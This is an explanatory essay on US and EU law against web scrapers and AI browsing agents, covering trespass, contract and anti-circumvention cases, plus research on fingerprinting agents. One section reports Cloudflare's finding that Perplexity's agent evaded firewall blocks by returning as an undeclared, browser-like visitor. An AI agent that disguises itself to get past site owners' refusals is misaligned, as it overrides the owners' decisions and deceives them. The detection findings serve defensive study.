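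Bidder's Edge placed a small load on eBay's systems. It made about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay put at up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it sent out. Bidder's Edge put the shares at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. eBay claimed damages of $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months, which it calculated as Bidder's Edge's proportional share of eBay's running costs. Whyte found that eBay had not shown that the crawler caused any extra cost or disruption. He also dismissed eBay's comparison with an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop, writing that in an accurate version the robots would be less than 2% of the customers and nobody would see them.

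In May 2000 the judge nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay until the trial. He reasoned that if he let the crawling continue, other aggregators would copy it, and together they could slow eBay's system down or make it unavailable. He found that California law did not require eBay "to wait for such a disaster".

Whyte also rejected the argument that nobody can trespass on a public website, because eBay's servers were private property that the public could use on eBay's conditions. Even if eBay had permitted individual queries, Bidder's Edge exceeded that permission by making repeated ones. On this reasoning, a shop that lets an agent open a page once hasn't necessarily agreed to 504 checks. The companies settled in 2001, before an appeals court ruled.

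### Hamidi's six emails

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected the idea, suggested by some of Whyte's language, that any unwanted use of a server is a trespass. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months, and continued after Intel told him to stop. The court held, by four votes to three, that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the recipient's computers or impairs how they work, or threatens to. Hamidi's emails did none of these. The majority refused to count the time employees spent reading the emails or the time Intel's staff spent trying to block them. It reasoned that counting the time spent on blocking would be circular, because it would treat the effort of preventing a wrong as the harm that makes it wrong.

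This is discouraging for site owners who pay for bot detection, since their fees are also a cost of prevention. Lost advertising income probably doesn't count either, because the server still works as it should. A bandwidth bill is better evidence. The majority noted that Intel hadn't shown any marginal cost from the emails, and eBay's figures didn't show one either. Read the Docs could have pointed to the $5,000 or more that one crawler's downloads cost it.

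The majority also quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says the owner of a movable object can't sue over harmless interference because the right to use reasonable force to stop it is protection enough. The equivalent for a website is a technical block, but site owners can block only the visitors they recognise, and an agent that looks like Chrome is harder to spot than a person interfering with a physical object.

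### Many agents, each harmless alone

The Hamidi decision left room for trespass claims based on the combined harm from several parties. The majority read the eBay decision as resting on the likelihood that others would imitate Bidder's Edge, and contrasted it with Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com (2000), in which a federal judge found no trespass partly because he saw no prospect of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray". Intel had likewise given no reason to think that others would copy Hamidi. A site owner complaining about persistent agents would have to speculate less about imitation, because several operators already run them.

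The result of a trespass claim depends on whose requests a court adds together. One user's agent, checking a television's price every hour, doesn't impair a server. The owner of a site that 100,000 agents were watching would have 100,000 hopeless claims if the law treated each user as the trespasser, but could rely on the total if it treated the operator as the trespasser. If each agent checked every five minutes, the total would be 28.8 million requests a day, or 288 times what Bidder's Edge sent.

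For cloud-browser agents, the operator seems the right defendant. Judge Whyte based the trespass on the electronic signals Bidder's Edge sent to eBay's computers, and Muse's signals mostly come from machines that Meta runs. Trespass doesn't depend on the meaning of "access", and the rule of lenity applies to criminal statutes. Comet is a harder case because the user's own computer sends the requests. But people can be liable in tort for harm they deliberately cause through others, so a site owner could argue that Perplexity is at least partly responsible because its model chooses the clicks.

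Causation is harder to establish when several operators contribute to an outage. Suppose a museum's ticket site can handle 20 agent requests a second on top of its human visitors. If three operators send eight each, the site receives 24 and fails. It would have coped if any one of them had sent nothing, so each operator caused the failure in the ordinary legal sense. If ten operators send three each, the site receives 30 and also fails. It would still have received 27 if any one of them had sent nothing, so each operator can truthfully say that the site would have failed anyway.

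In pollution cases, courts have dealt with harm caused by many small contributors. In Warren v. Parkhurst, a New York case from 1904, a landowner sued about two dozen businesses over a polluted creek. The court let him proceed against them together, although none had discharged enough waste to do much harm alone. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this approach to the operators of AI agents that together burden a server.

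The closest attempt so far is a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd.*, Judge William Alsup (2024) considered X's allegations about scrapers as a group. X said scrapers made up only 3–5% of its traffic, but 10–20% at some moments and 99% of the requests to some parts of the site. It said they caused intermittent server failures and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. In November 2024, Alsup decided that these allegations were enough for a trespass claim to go ahead. But he assumed the point that would matter most to the museum, that a valid claim about scrapers in general would also be valid against Bright Data, because Bright Data hadn't disputed it.

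Bright Data argued that X's spending on servers was a cost of prevention, like Intel's staff time. Alsup disagreed, because the extra servers showed how far scrapers had impaired the original ones. A website owner who responds to agents by buying more servers may therefore have a better trespass claim than one who buys bot detection, even if detection would have been cheaper.

### From hiQ's victory to its $500,000 judgment

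A website owner can bring a contract claim without showing that its server was overloaded. hiQ Labs used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, but hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that preserved its access to the profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, because the CFAA probably didn't apply to public pages. McCarthy's *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* quotes the 2019 decision, in which the judges were also wary of giving companies like LinkedIn "free rein to decide, on any basis" who may collect and use such data.

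Even after these decisions, scraping public pages could still breach a contract. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibits scraping. In November 2022, the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping and by paying contractors who viewed profiles through fake accounts. He left open whether LinkedIn had waited too long to object. The next month, the companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, which also had to stop scraping LinkedIn and destroy the data it had collected.

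A judgment that the parties agree to sets no precedent, but it can still be an effective remedy. LinkedIn has since secured a similar permanent ban on two software companies it accused of "industrial-scale" scraping, according to Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*.

### The two Bright Data cases

Chen also decided Meta's lawsuit against Bright Data, which had scraped Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 he found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out, Techdirt (2024) reports. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month and did not appeal. The decision depended on how Meta had worded its terms, so other companies could try to write broader ones. Meta was objecting to a company that read its public pages without asking, which is roughly the position site owners are in with Muse.

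X lost the first ruling that May for a different reason. Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced X's state-law claims about copying. X doesn't own what its users post, and copyright doesn't protect facts such as who follows whom. Alsup reasoned that X was using its terms to take over users' right to decide who copies their posts, to prevent fair use and to restrict the copying of facts that copyright law leaves free. According to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), courts have usually asked only whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different from a copyright claim. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, welcomes Alsup's approach but acknowledges that very few courts have taken it.

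Alsup's November order barred X's copying claims but let it pursue claims about access to its servers, including trespass and breach of contract. Bright Data responded with antitrust claims, most of which survived X's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) reports that X then lost on summary judgment because it couldn't prove actual damage, although that description would also fit the May 2024 dismissal.

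Another judge in the same federal court was more receptive to contract claims. Reddit sued Anthropic over the scraping of its posts to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson held that copyright law displaced none of the claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She did not rule on whether the claims should succeed.

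This disagreement matters less for persistent agents than for companies that sell data or train models on it. An agent watching a campsite's booking page copies very little that anyone would pay for. The campsite's operator objects to the visits, and even Alsup allowed state-law claims about visits.

### When terms bind a visitor

Clicking "I agree" when opening an account usually counts as accepting a site's terms, but merely visiting a page with a link to the terms at the bottom usually doesn't. Zyte's *Bright Data X Lawsuit* explains that a visitor who hasn't read the terms is bound only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the visitor did something that clearly showed agreement. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link at the foot of the page, even though the link was sometimes close to the checkout button.

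A website's terms can bind a visitor who knows about them, even if the site displays them poorly. According to Zyte, which itself sells scraping tools, Alsup found that X had a contract with Bright Data because Bright Data was a sophisticated company that knew X's terms. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), a federal appeals court in New York reached a similar result because Verio queried Register.com's database every day and saw the terms each time. The judges compared Verio to someone who keeps taking apples from a roadside stand after noticing the sign with the price.

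An operator that has received a letter quoting a site's terms can hardly say it didn't know them. Such a letter costs little, so even a volunteer could strengthen a future claim by sending one, if they know which company to write to. eBay's terms were little use against Bidder's Edge because Judge Whyte was unsure whether they had banned robots when the crawling began, or whether Bidder's Edge had ever agreed to them.

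Agents complicate the question of whether a user had notice of a site's terms. A model that works from the page's outline receives the link to the terms at the bottom, whereas a person may never scroll that far. But the courts developed their test for people, and a judge is unlikely to hold a user to terms because her agent processed a link she never saw.

### Whether an agent's click binds its user

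Suppose the agent goes further and finds the cheapest television at a shop its user has never heard of, opens an account for her, ticks the box accepting the terms and buys the set. She has probably made a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did. The drafters' comments describe such software as a tool of the person using it. The Ninth Circuit also called Comet's Assistant a tool, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity from Amazon's hacking claim also makes it more likely that users are bound by the terms their agents accept.

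Not having seen the terms is a weak objection for the user, because people who tick the box themselves rarely read the terms either, and courts still hold them to the contract. She has a better objection if the agent exceeded her instructions, for example by adding a three-year service plan. If the agent were human, the shop could generally hold her only to purchases he had, or appeared to have, authority to make. But a shop that thinks it is dealing with the customer herself has no reason to wonder about authority. The model law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but not mistakes made by their own software. She may have to take the matter up with the agent's operator.

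If the shop's terms prohibit agents, the user breaks the contract as soon as her agent accepts it. This gives the shop grounds to close her account but little else, since one customer's agent does hardly any damage. The operator's agents together may do a lot of damage, but the operator isn't a party to the contract.

The operator could also be liable for interference with contract. Under Alsup's test, the shop must have a valid contract that the operator knows about, and the operator must intentionally induce a breach that causes damage. He let X make this claim because Bright Data allegedly sold tools that helped its customers break X's terms. He accepted two kinds of damage as plausible: the strain on X's servers and the API fees those customers would otherwise have paid X.

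Amazon could say much the same about Muse, because it told Meta that it didn't want the agent in its store. It might also claim lost advertising income, which a trespass claim probably wouldn't cover. But it would have to show that Muse's users would otherwise have come to the store themselves, and judges may be hard to convince about such losses. X is also suing two nonprofits over scraped posts they used to study hate speech, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one of the appeals judges questioned X's claim for contract damages.

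### Ryanair and the unprotected database

European law treats contracts about unprotected data quite differently from the way Judge Alsup did. The Dutch company PR Aviation ran a website for comparing and booking cheap flights, and took some of its data from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes without a licence.

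The EU's Database Directive protects a database if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original, or if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. In return, it gives lawful users some rights that no contract can take away, such as extracting small parts of the database. Ryanair's dispute with PR Aviation reached the EU's Court of Justice on the assumption that Ryanair's database had neither kind of protection. PR Aviation argued that it should still have a lawful user's rights.

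In January 2015, the Court of Justice decided that the directive's limits on contracts don't apply to a database that the directive doesn't protect. Ryanair could therefore restrict scraping by contract, subject to national law. Because it had no rights in the data, it had more contractual freedom than a company with a protected database. Alsup, by contrast, treated the fact that nobody owned X's follower lists as a reason against enforcing X's terms.

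In the EU, a site that makes every visitor tick a box to accept its terms has a fairly good contract claim against an operator whose own software ticks it. A claim against the operator's users would be weaker, because PR Aviation was a business, while most people with a personal agent are consumers, and other EU rules let consumers challenge unfair terms. The decision also doesn't help a site that only has a link to its terms at the foot of its pages, because national law still determines whether a visitor has agreed to them.

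### Proving a claim and finding the defendant

| Claim | What the site owner must prove | Main difficulty with persistent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels (California) | Intentional, unauthorised use that impairs the server or threatens to | Making one defendant answer for the combined load |
| Breach of contract (US) | Terms that the visitor accepted, a breach and damage | The user may have accepted the terms, but the operator usually hasn't |
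| Interference with contract (California) | A valid contract that the operator knew of and induced users to break, and damage | Showing inducement, and a loss that the breach caused |
| Breach of contract (EU, unprotected database) | Acceptance and breach under national law | Consumers may be able to challenge the terms |

None of these claims is any use until the owner knows whom to sue. eBay had negotiated with Bidder's Edge, which issued a press release when it resumed listing eBay's auctions. The museum might have only a cloud provider's address and a generic browser description. In the US, it could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to order the cloud provider to identify its customer. It would need a lawyer and logs that it hadn't deleted. The customer might turn out to be a proxy company, and the museum would then have to ask for another order. If the requests came through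 home broadband, they might be traced only to a household that knew nothing about them.

Even after finding the operator, the owner may not be able to show how much of the load the operator caused. X said that only Bright Data knew its exact share of the scraping, and Alsup let the claim proceed without a figure. X would still have to get that figure from Bright Data during the lawsuit, which is expensive. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, advise retailers to record their blocks, the agents that evade them and any disruption to the business. A large shop can probably do that with its existing staff.

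Site owners have one advantage in court because they often need only one successful claim to get an injunction, so a company that wants access usually has to defeat every claim (McCarthy, 2025, *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*). But this helps only owners who can afford to sue. Authors Alliance wants the law to deal with harmful scraping through tort and contract claims based on proven harm, and notes that such harm falls especially on small institutions with fragile servers. Those institutions are also the least able to pay to prove it. If agents overloaded its ticket site, the museum would almost certainly spend less on a larger server than on a lawsuit.

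## Perplexity's undeclared crawler and the laws against circumvention

A site owner who can't afford a lawsuit can still block a visitor, but the block is little use if the visitor returns and hides its identity. Two US laws make it illegal to bypass certain blocks. Congress wrote one to protect films, music and software from piracy, and the other to stop brokers from buying up concert tickets with automated software. Site owners have used the first against AI companies and the scrapers that supply them, with mixed results. The second targets conduct closer to what a background buying agent does.

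### Cloudflare's test

In 2025, some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites even though they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewalls were blocking both bots, then built a test, which it published that August.

Cloudflare's engineers bought several new domain names that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in the sites' robots.txt files and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their contents in detail. The engineers found that after a firewall refused a declared bot, a visitor that looked like an ordinary browser would fetch the page instead, from IP addresses that Perplexity doesn't list as its own. When they blocked this visitor too,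 Perplexity relied on other sources and its answers became vaguer.

Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day from Perplexity across its network and attributed another 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day to the company. If that attribution is correct, undeclared requests made up between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's total.

The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when they removed the robots.txt rule and showed it a block page. Since then, OpenAI has withdrawn its promise that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

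### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) argues that the company's declared requests are not scraping, because its assistant fetches a page only when a person asks something and uses the content immediately, without storing it or training on it. It also says that Cloudflare mistook traffic from other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity says it sends fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic.

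The first argument has some merit. Every fetch in the test followed a question, so the test can't show that Perplexity was crawling unprompted. But acting for a user is at best a reason to ignore robots.txt. It doesn't explain why an unnamed visitor fetched the page after a firewall had refused the named one. Perplexity compares its assistant to a human assistant, but a human assistant turned away from a shop wouldn't normally return and hide who they were.

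The BrowserBase argument casts more doubt on Cloudflare's daily totals than on its test. Perplexity had the contents of the test pages, so somebody must have fetched them, and its answers got worse once Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor. If BrowserBase did the fetching, it was presumably working for Perplexity. The 3 to 6 million daily requests are less certain because Cloudflare attributed them by fingerprinting, and different customers of one cloud-browser company could well leave similar traces. Cloudflare didn't publish enough of its method for outsiders to check, and Perplexity says Cloudflare refused to answer questions. The test is therefore good evidence that Perplexity got round blocks, though not a reliable guide to how often it did so. Perplexity's and BrowserBase's logs would probably settle how often, but neither company is obliged to show them to a site owner who hasn't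 sued.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers, including non-paying ones, a rule that blocks the undeclared crawler. Perplexity objected that this creates a two-tier internet, where people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools. The worry is reasonable, because Cloudflare handles traffic for so many sites and sells protection from bots. But the dispute began with site owners who had decided to refuse Perplexity.

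### What section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The standard example of such a measure is the encryption on a DVD. A second ban covers making or supplying tools and services for this circumvention, and a third covers tools for defeating measures that prevent copying rather than access.

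Section 1201 attracts site owners because a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of the owner's losses. If an agent had to get past an access control for each of its 504 checks of the television page, the minimum award would be $100,800. The law's use against scrapers continues a long effort to stretch it, as companies have also tried to use it against refilled printer cartridges and garage door openers.

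A site owner must show that the page contains a copyrighted work, that a measure controls access to the work with the copyright owner's authority, and that the defendant got around the measure without that authority. Courts disagree on whether the circumvention must also have some connection with copyright infringement. Such a requirement would help defend an agent that only reads a price and reports it to its user.

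Under section 1201, a measure "effectively" controls access if a visitor ordinarily has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A weak lock can therefore qualify, but a request to stay out can't. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and entertainment sites, lost its claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, because a crawler needs no key to get past the file and can simply disregard it. In the December 2025 ruling in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Judge Sidney Stein in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (Sookman, 2025).

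Sookman adds that Stein let other claims continue, including one about copyright infringement in ChatGPT's answers. The wider litigation over news articles had reached motions for summary judgment by September 2026. On Stein's reasoning, Perplexity's disregard of robots.txt on Cloudflare's test sites would not violate section 1201. Getting past the firewall rules is closer to what the law forbids, though a defendant could argue that a firewall requires nothing of a visitor if it blocks two named bots and admits everyone else.

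### SearchGuard in two courts

SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. In January 2025, after tens of thousands of working hours of development, Google introduced SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is a person or a program. SerpApi got past it by making its requests look like those of ordinary users. Google and Reddit have each sued over this, and their cases have developed differently.

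Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) estimates that SerpApi's queries make up 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's traffic, at least as large a share as Bidder's Edge had of eBay's. But Google could hardly say the queries strained its servers, which a trespass claim in California now requires and Section 1201 does not. SerpApi calculated that even the minimum damages, based on Google's count of SerpApi's queries, would total $7.06 trillion.

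In July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the part of the case about ordinary search results. Links and facts are not copyrighted works, so a system that guards a page of them doesn't control access to a copyrighted work. She let Google try again with its claim over content it licenses from others, such as pictures in the information boxes beside its results, but only if it could show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard.

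Google then named four sources of authority: an agreement with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) replied in its motion to dismiss that Google had paraphrased these agreements without quoting the operative terms, and that a promise to prevent "unauthorized access" might only mean protecting Google's internal servers from hackers. It also pointed out that the only specific examples of protected content in the new complaint were photographs of two baseball players, one of them a 1921 picture of Babe Ruth now in the public domain.

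On November 9, Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources. She said she would dismiss the case for good unless Google amended its complaint again by November 30. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she has not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful. She agreed with Google that disguising automated requests to pass a system like SearchGuard can be circumvention, but ruled against Google because of what SearchGuard protected and who had authorised it.

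Reddit did better in New York, where it alleged that SerpApi got past SearchGuard to collect extracts from Reddit posts in Google's results, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to feed those extracts into its answers. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises a ruling from the summer of 2026 that let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims go ahead. The judge found it plausible that some extracts were original enough for copyright because they ran to several sentences. Reddit had also described specific terms in its agreement with Google that restricted use of its content and required protection against unauthorised access. Google's first complaint lacked this kind of detail, so the two courts disagree less than their results suggest.

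In the New York case, the defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read. The judge disagreed, comparing it to a face-recognition lock that opens a house for residents but not for other visitors. A page that anyone may read can therefore still be legally closed to software. The judge didn't need to decide whether a site may use such a lock to keep out an agent sent by a particular person, much as a resident might send someone to fetch something from the house.

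The judge also held that Perplexity could be a direct violator, although it had bought the circumvention from SerpApi. According to the complaint, Perplexity ran the queries itself and set their parameters. Much the same could be true of the operator of a cloud-browser agent. Comet's operator would have a better defence, at least if other judges followed the Ninth Circuit in treating the Assistant as the user's tool.

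All this came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Reddit still has to prove them.

### The paywall blocker in Brave

On November 2, 2026, the New York Times and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. They accuse it of copying their articles into its search index and selling the text to AI companies. In one of the Times's tests, Brave's paid service returned 1,291 of an article's 1,295 words, according to *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the newspapers also allege Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name. News Corp had made a similar complaint in a July suit, according to *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026).

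An AI company that buys text from such an index can answer questions about a newspaper's article without contacting the newspaper's server. The newspaper has no visit to block or charge for, and it may not learn who read the article. An agent that used the index would reduce the load on the site's server, but that would be little help to a publisher that depends on subscriptions and advertising.

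The newspapers use section 1201 against a setting in Brave's browser that gets readers past paywalls, and treat the hidden crawler as ordinary copyright infringement. That was probably sensible, because a paywall is much closer to a lock than robots.txt is. Newspapers also generally own what lies behind their paywalls, so they should avoid Google's difficulty over authority. When the suits became public, Brave had not answered in court and no judge had ruled on the claims.

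The paywall setting also resembles a local-browser agent more than a scraper does, because the reader switches it on and it works on the reader's own device. If it circumvents anything, the reader may be circumventing and Brave may be supplying the means, both of which Section 1201 prohibits.

### Ticketmaster v. RMG and the supplier's liability

A California court had already dealt with a supplier of buying software in Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies. RMG sold ticket brokers a program that searched Ticketmaster's site and reserved tickets automatically. Ticketmaster made buyers solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and RMG's program got brokers past it. In October 2007, Judge Audrey Collins ordered RMG to stop supplying the program while the case continued.

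RMG argued that the CAPTCHA regulated ticket sales, not access to copyrighted works. Collins thought it did both, because nobody could reach Ticketmaster's purchase pages without solving it and Ticketmaster owned the copyright in those pages. She found that Ticketmaster was likely to win its claims under the ban on supplying circumvention tools, for copyright infringement and for breach of its terms of use. She was not persuaded by the anti-hacking claim, because Ticketmaster had not shown the required $5,000 loss. In 2008, the court entered judgment against RMG for $18.2 million.

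It made no difference that brokers, rather than RMG, were buying the tickets. A similar argument protected Perplexity in the Comet decision, but section 1201, unlike the CFAA, has a separate rule for suppliers. A company can therefore be liable for what it supplied to a visitor even if a court accepts that the company itself did not visit the site.

The rule for suppliers should not reach most general-purpose agents, because it covers only tools designed primarily for circumvention, tools with little other commercial use, and tools marketed for circumvention. Brokers bought RMG's program to beat Ticketmaster's controls, whereas people use Muse to compare prices and book tables. However, the rule also covers parts of a product, so an operator that added a feature mainly to defeat bot checks might violate it even if the rest of the agent were useful. The Brave case could show how judges treat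 such a feature in a browser with many lawful uses.

Shops are in some ways better placed than Google to use this law. A small shop that writes its own descriptions and photographs its own goods owns copyright in its product pages, and it can authorise its own bot detection. Amazon falls between Google and the small shop, since sellers supply many of its pictures and customers write its reviews. It would have to point to pages whose copyright it owns or show that the people who supplied the material had authorised its controls. Prices are facts that nobody owns, so a shop that protected only a list of prices would have the same problem Google has with ordinary search results.

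### The BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, doesn't depend on copyright. It bans bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits on purchases, such as six tickets per customer, or its posted rules about the order in which people may buy. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events such as concerts and matches at venues that hold more than 200 people. It doesn't cover campsite pitches, restaurant tables or discounted televisions. Members of Congress have several times proposed a similar law for ordinary retail goods, called the Stopping Grinch Bots Act.

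Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general can enforce the Act. The FTC brought no case for more than four years. In January 2021 it announced settlements with three New York brokers and their owners, who it said had used automated software to help buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. The FTC then brought no new case for another four years.

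President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the BOTS Act rigorously in March 2025. In August the agency sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months, for nearly $57 million. Key had sued the FTC first, arguing that the Act didn't apply because Key used no bots. The Act's name supports that argument, but its text forbids circumvention by any means. A person can therefore break the Act by getting round a ticket limit by hand, and using a bot may be legal under it if the bot obeys the limit.

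In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its ticket limits and still let them resell the tickets on its platform, where it collected another fee. This was an unexpected use of the Act, which protects Ticketmaster's own systems. The case also shows a weakness in leaving enforcement to public agencies, because the business that sets a limit may not mind much if someone breaks it, and the fans who lose tickets can't sue.

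### A fan's agent in the queue

Suppose a fan asks her agent to buy two concert tickets when the sale opens at 10 a.m., with a limit of six per customer. The agent joins the online queue, waits its turn, asks her to approve the price and pays. It has probably broken neither law, even if the seller's terms prohibit agents, because it hasn't circumvented any measure, and speed alone doesn't count as circumvention.

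But both laws could apply if the seller shows a CAPTCHA and the agent solves it without her, and neither has an exception for people buying for themselves. It is safer for an operator to have the agent pass the CAPTCHA to her to solve, because the seller then gets the human check it asked for.

| | Section 1201 | BOTS Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Copyrighted works behind an access control | Posted limits and queue rules for event tickets |
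| Who can bring a civil case | Anyone whom the violation injures | The FTC and state attorneys general |
| Supplying a tool | Illegal if circumvention is its main purpose or selling point | No separate ban |
| An agent that passes no barrier | Not caught | Not caught |
| An agent that defeats a bot check | Possibly caught, if a copyrighted work is behind it | Possibly caught, if the check enforces a ticket rule |

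The fan faces little legal risk in practice. The FTC has pursued companies that handled thousands of tickets, and a court can reduce or cancel damages under section 1201 for someone who had no reason to know she was breaking the law. An operator can't easily claim such ignorance about a feature it built. But the BOTS Act has no separate ban on supplying software, so the FTC would need to show that the operator itself circumvented the seller's controls. That would be easier to show if the agent ran in a cloud browser than if it ran on the fan's laptop.

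The Act leaves a gap when a sale is popular. If 50,000 fans send agents that all join the queue in the first second, each agent may follow the limit and the order of the queue, but people without agents will still end up behind them. The seller could hold a lottery among everyone who registers beforehand, which would make speed irrelevant.

These laws also don't help much with the server load that agents cause. The museum whose ticket site failed under the combined traffic of several operators' agents could not use either law if the agents had simply opened its pages. Wikipedia could put a puzzle in front of its articles, but Wikimedia would probably struggle to show that the contributors had authorised it. They own the copyright in what they write, and they publish it under a licence that forbids reusers to add technical measures restricting what the licence allows.

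## Experiments in telling agents from people

Blocks, terms of use and lawsuits do little to help a site owner who can't tell which visitors are agents. In 2026, four groups of researchers tested how well a website can recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. Three of the groups got nearly perfect scores on their own test sites, but the task is much harder for a real shop, because almost all its visitors are people and new agents keep appearing.

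### What a visit reveals

A site first receives a visitor's network address, which usually shows whether the connection comes from a data centre or a home. To set up the encrypted connection, the visitor's software then sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports. Browsers and simple scripts tend to send different lists, so a script that names a browser in its user-agent string may send a list that doesn't match that browser's.

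Once the page has loaded, a script on it can ask the browser for properties such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. It can also record typing, scrolling and pointer movement. Wang and colleagues found that a person's pointer traces a path across the page, whereas an agent's appears directly where it clicks. Several agents pasted text into forms instead of typing it. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, did type, but it left only about a thousandth of a second between releasing one key and pressing the next.

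A cloud-browser agent mostly reveals details of its operator's machines, which tend to be alike. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reported 13 processor cores, an unusual number, and a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) independently recorded the same two values in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. The network address is a less dependable way to identify an agent. In their tests, 88% of the ChatGPT agent's addresses belonged to hosting companies, compared with at most 2% for two other cloud agents, Skyvern and the standard cloud version of Browser Use. Loosemore found much the same with Muse.

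A local-browser agent uses the user's own computer and connection, so at the first stages it looks like the user. Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser had identical browser properties when run on the same Mac. A site has to rely much more on behaviour to tell such agents from one another or from the computer's owner.

### How well the classifiers did

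All four groups trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. For "FP-Agent", Wang and colleagues built a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each: Atlas, the ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers.

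Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Three of the agents were computer-using versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the others were the open-source AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Some pages were deliberately awkward, such as one with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel.

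Fayolle and colleagues tried to tell agents from people without considering visitors' behaviour. They collected 1,383 visits from six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, the ChatGPT agent and Skyvern), some older automation tools and their own browsing.

The table gives each classifier's F1 score. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 1, and the score falls when it misses members of a group or wrongly puts others into that group.

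| Evidence used | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.54 |
| Connection set-up | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | with browser properties |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
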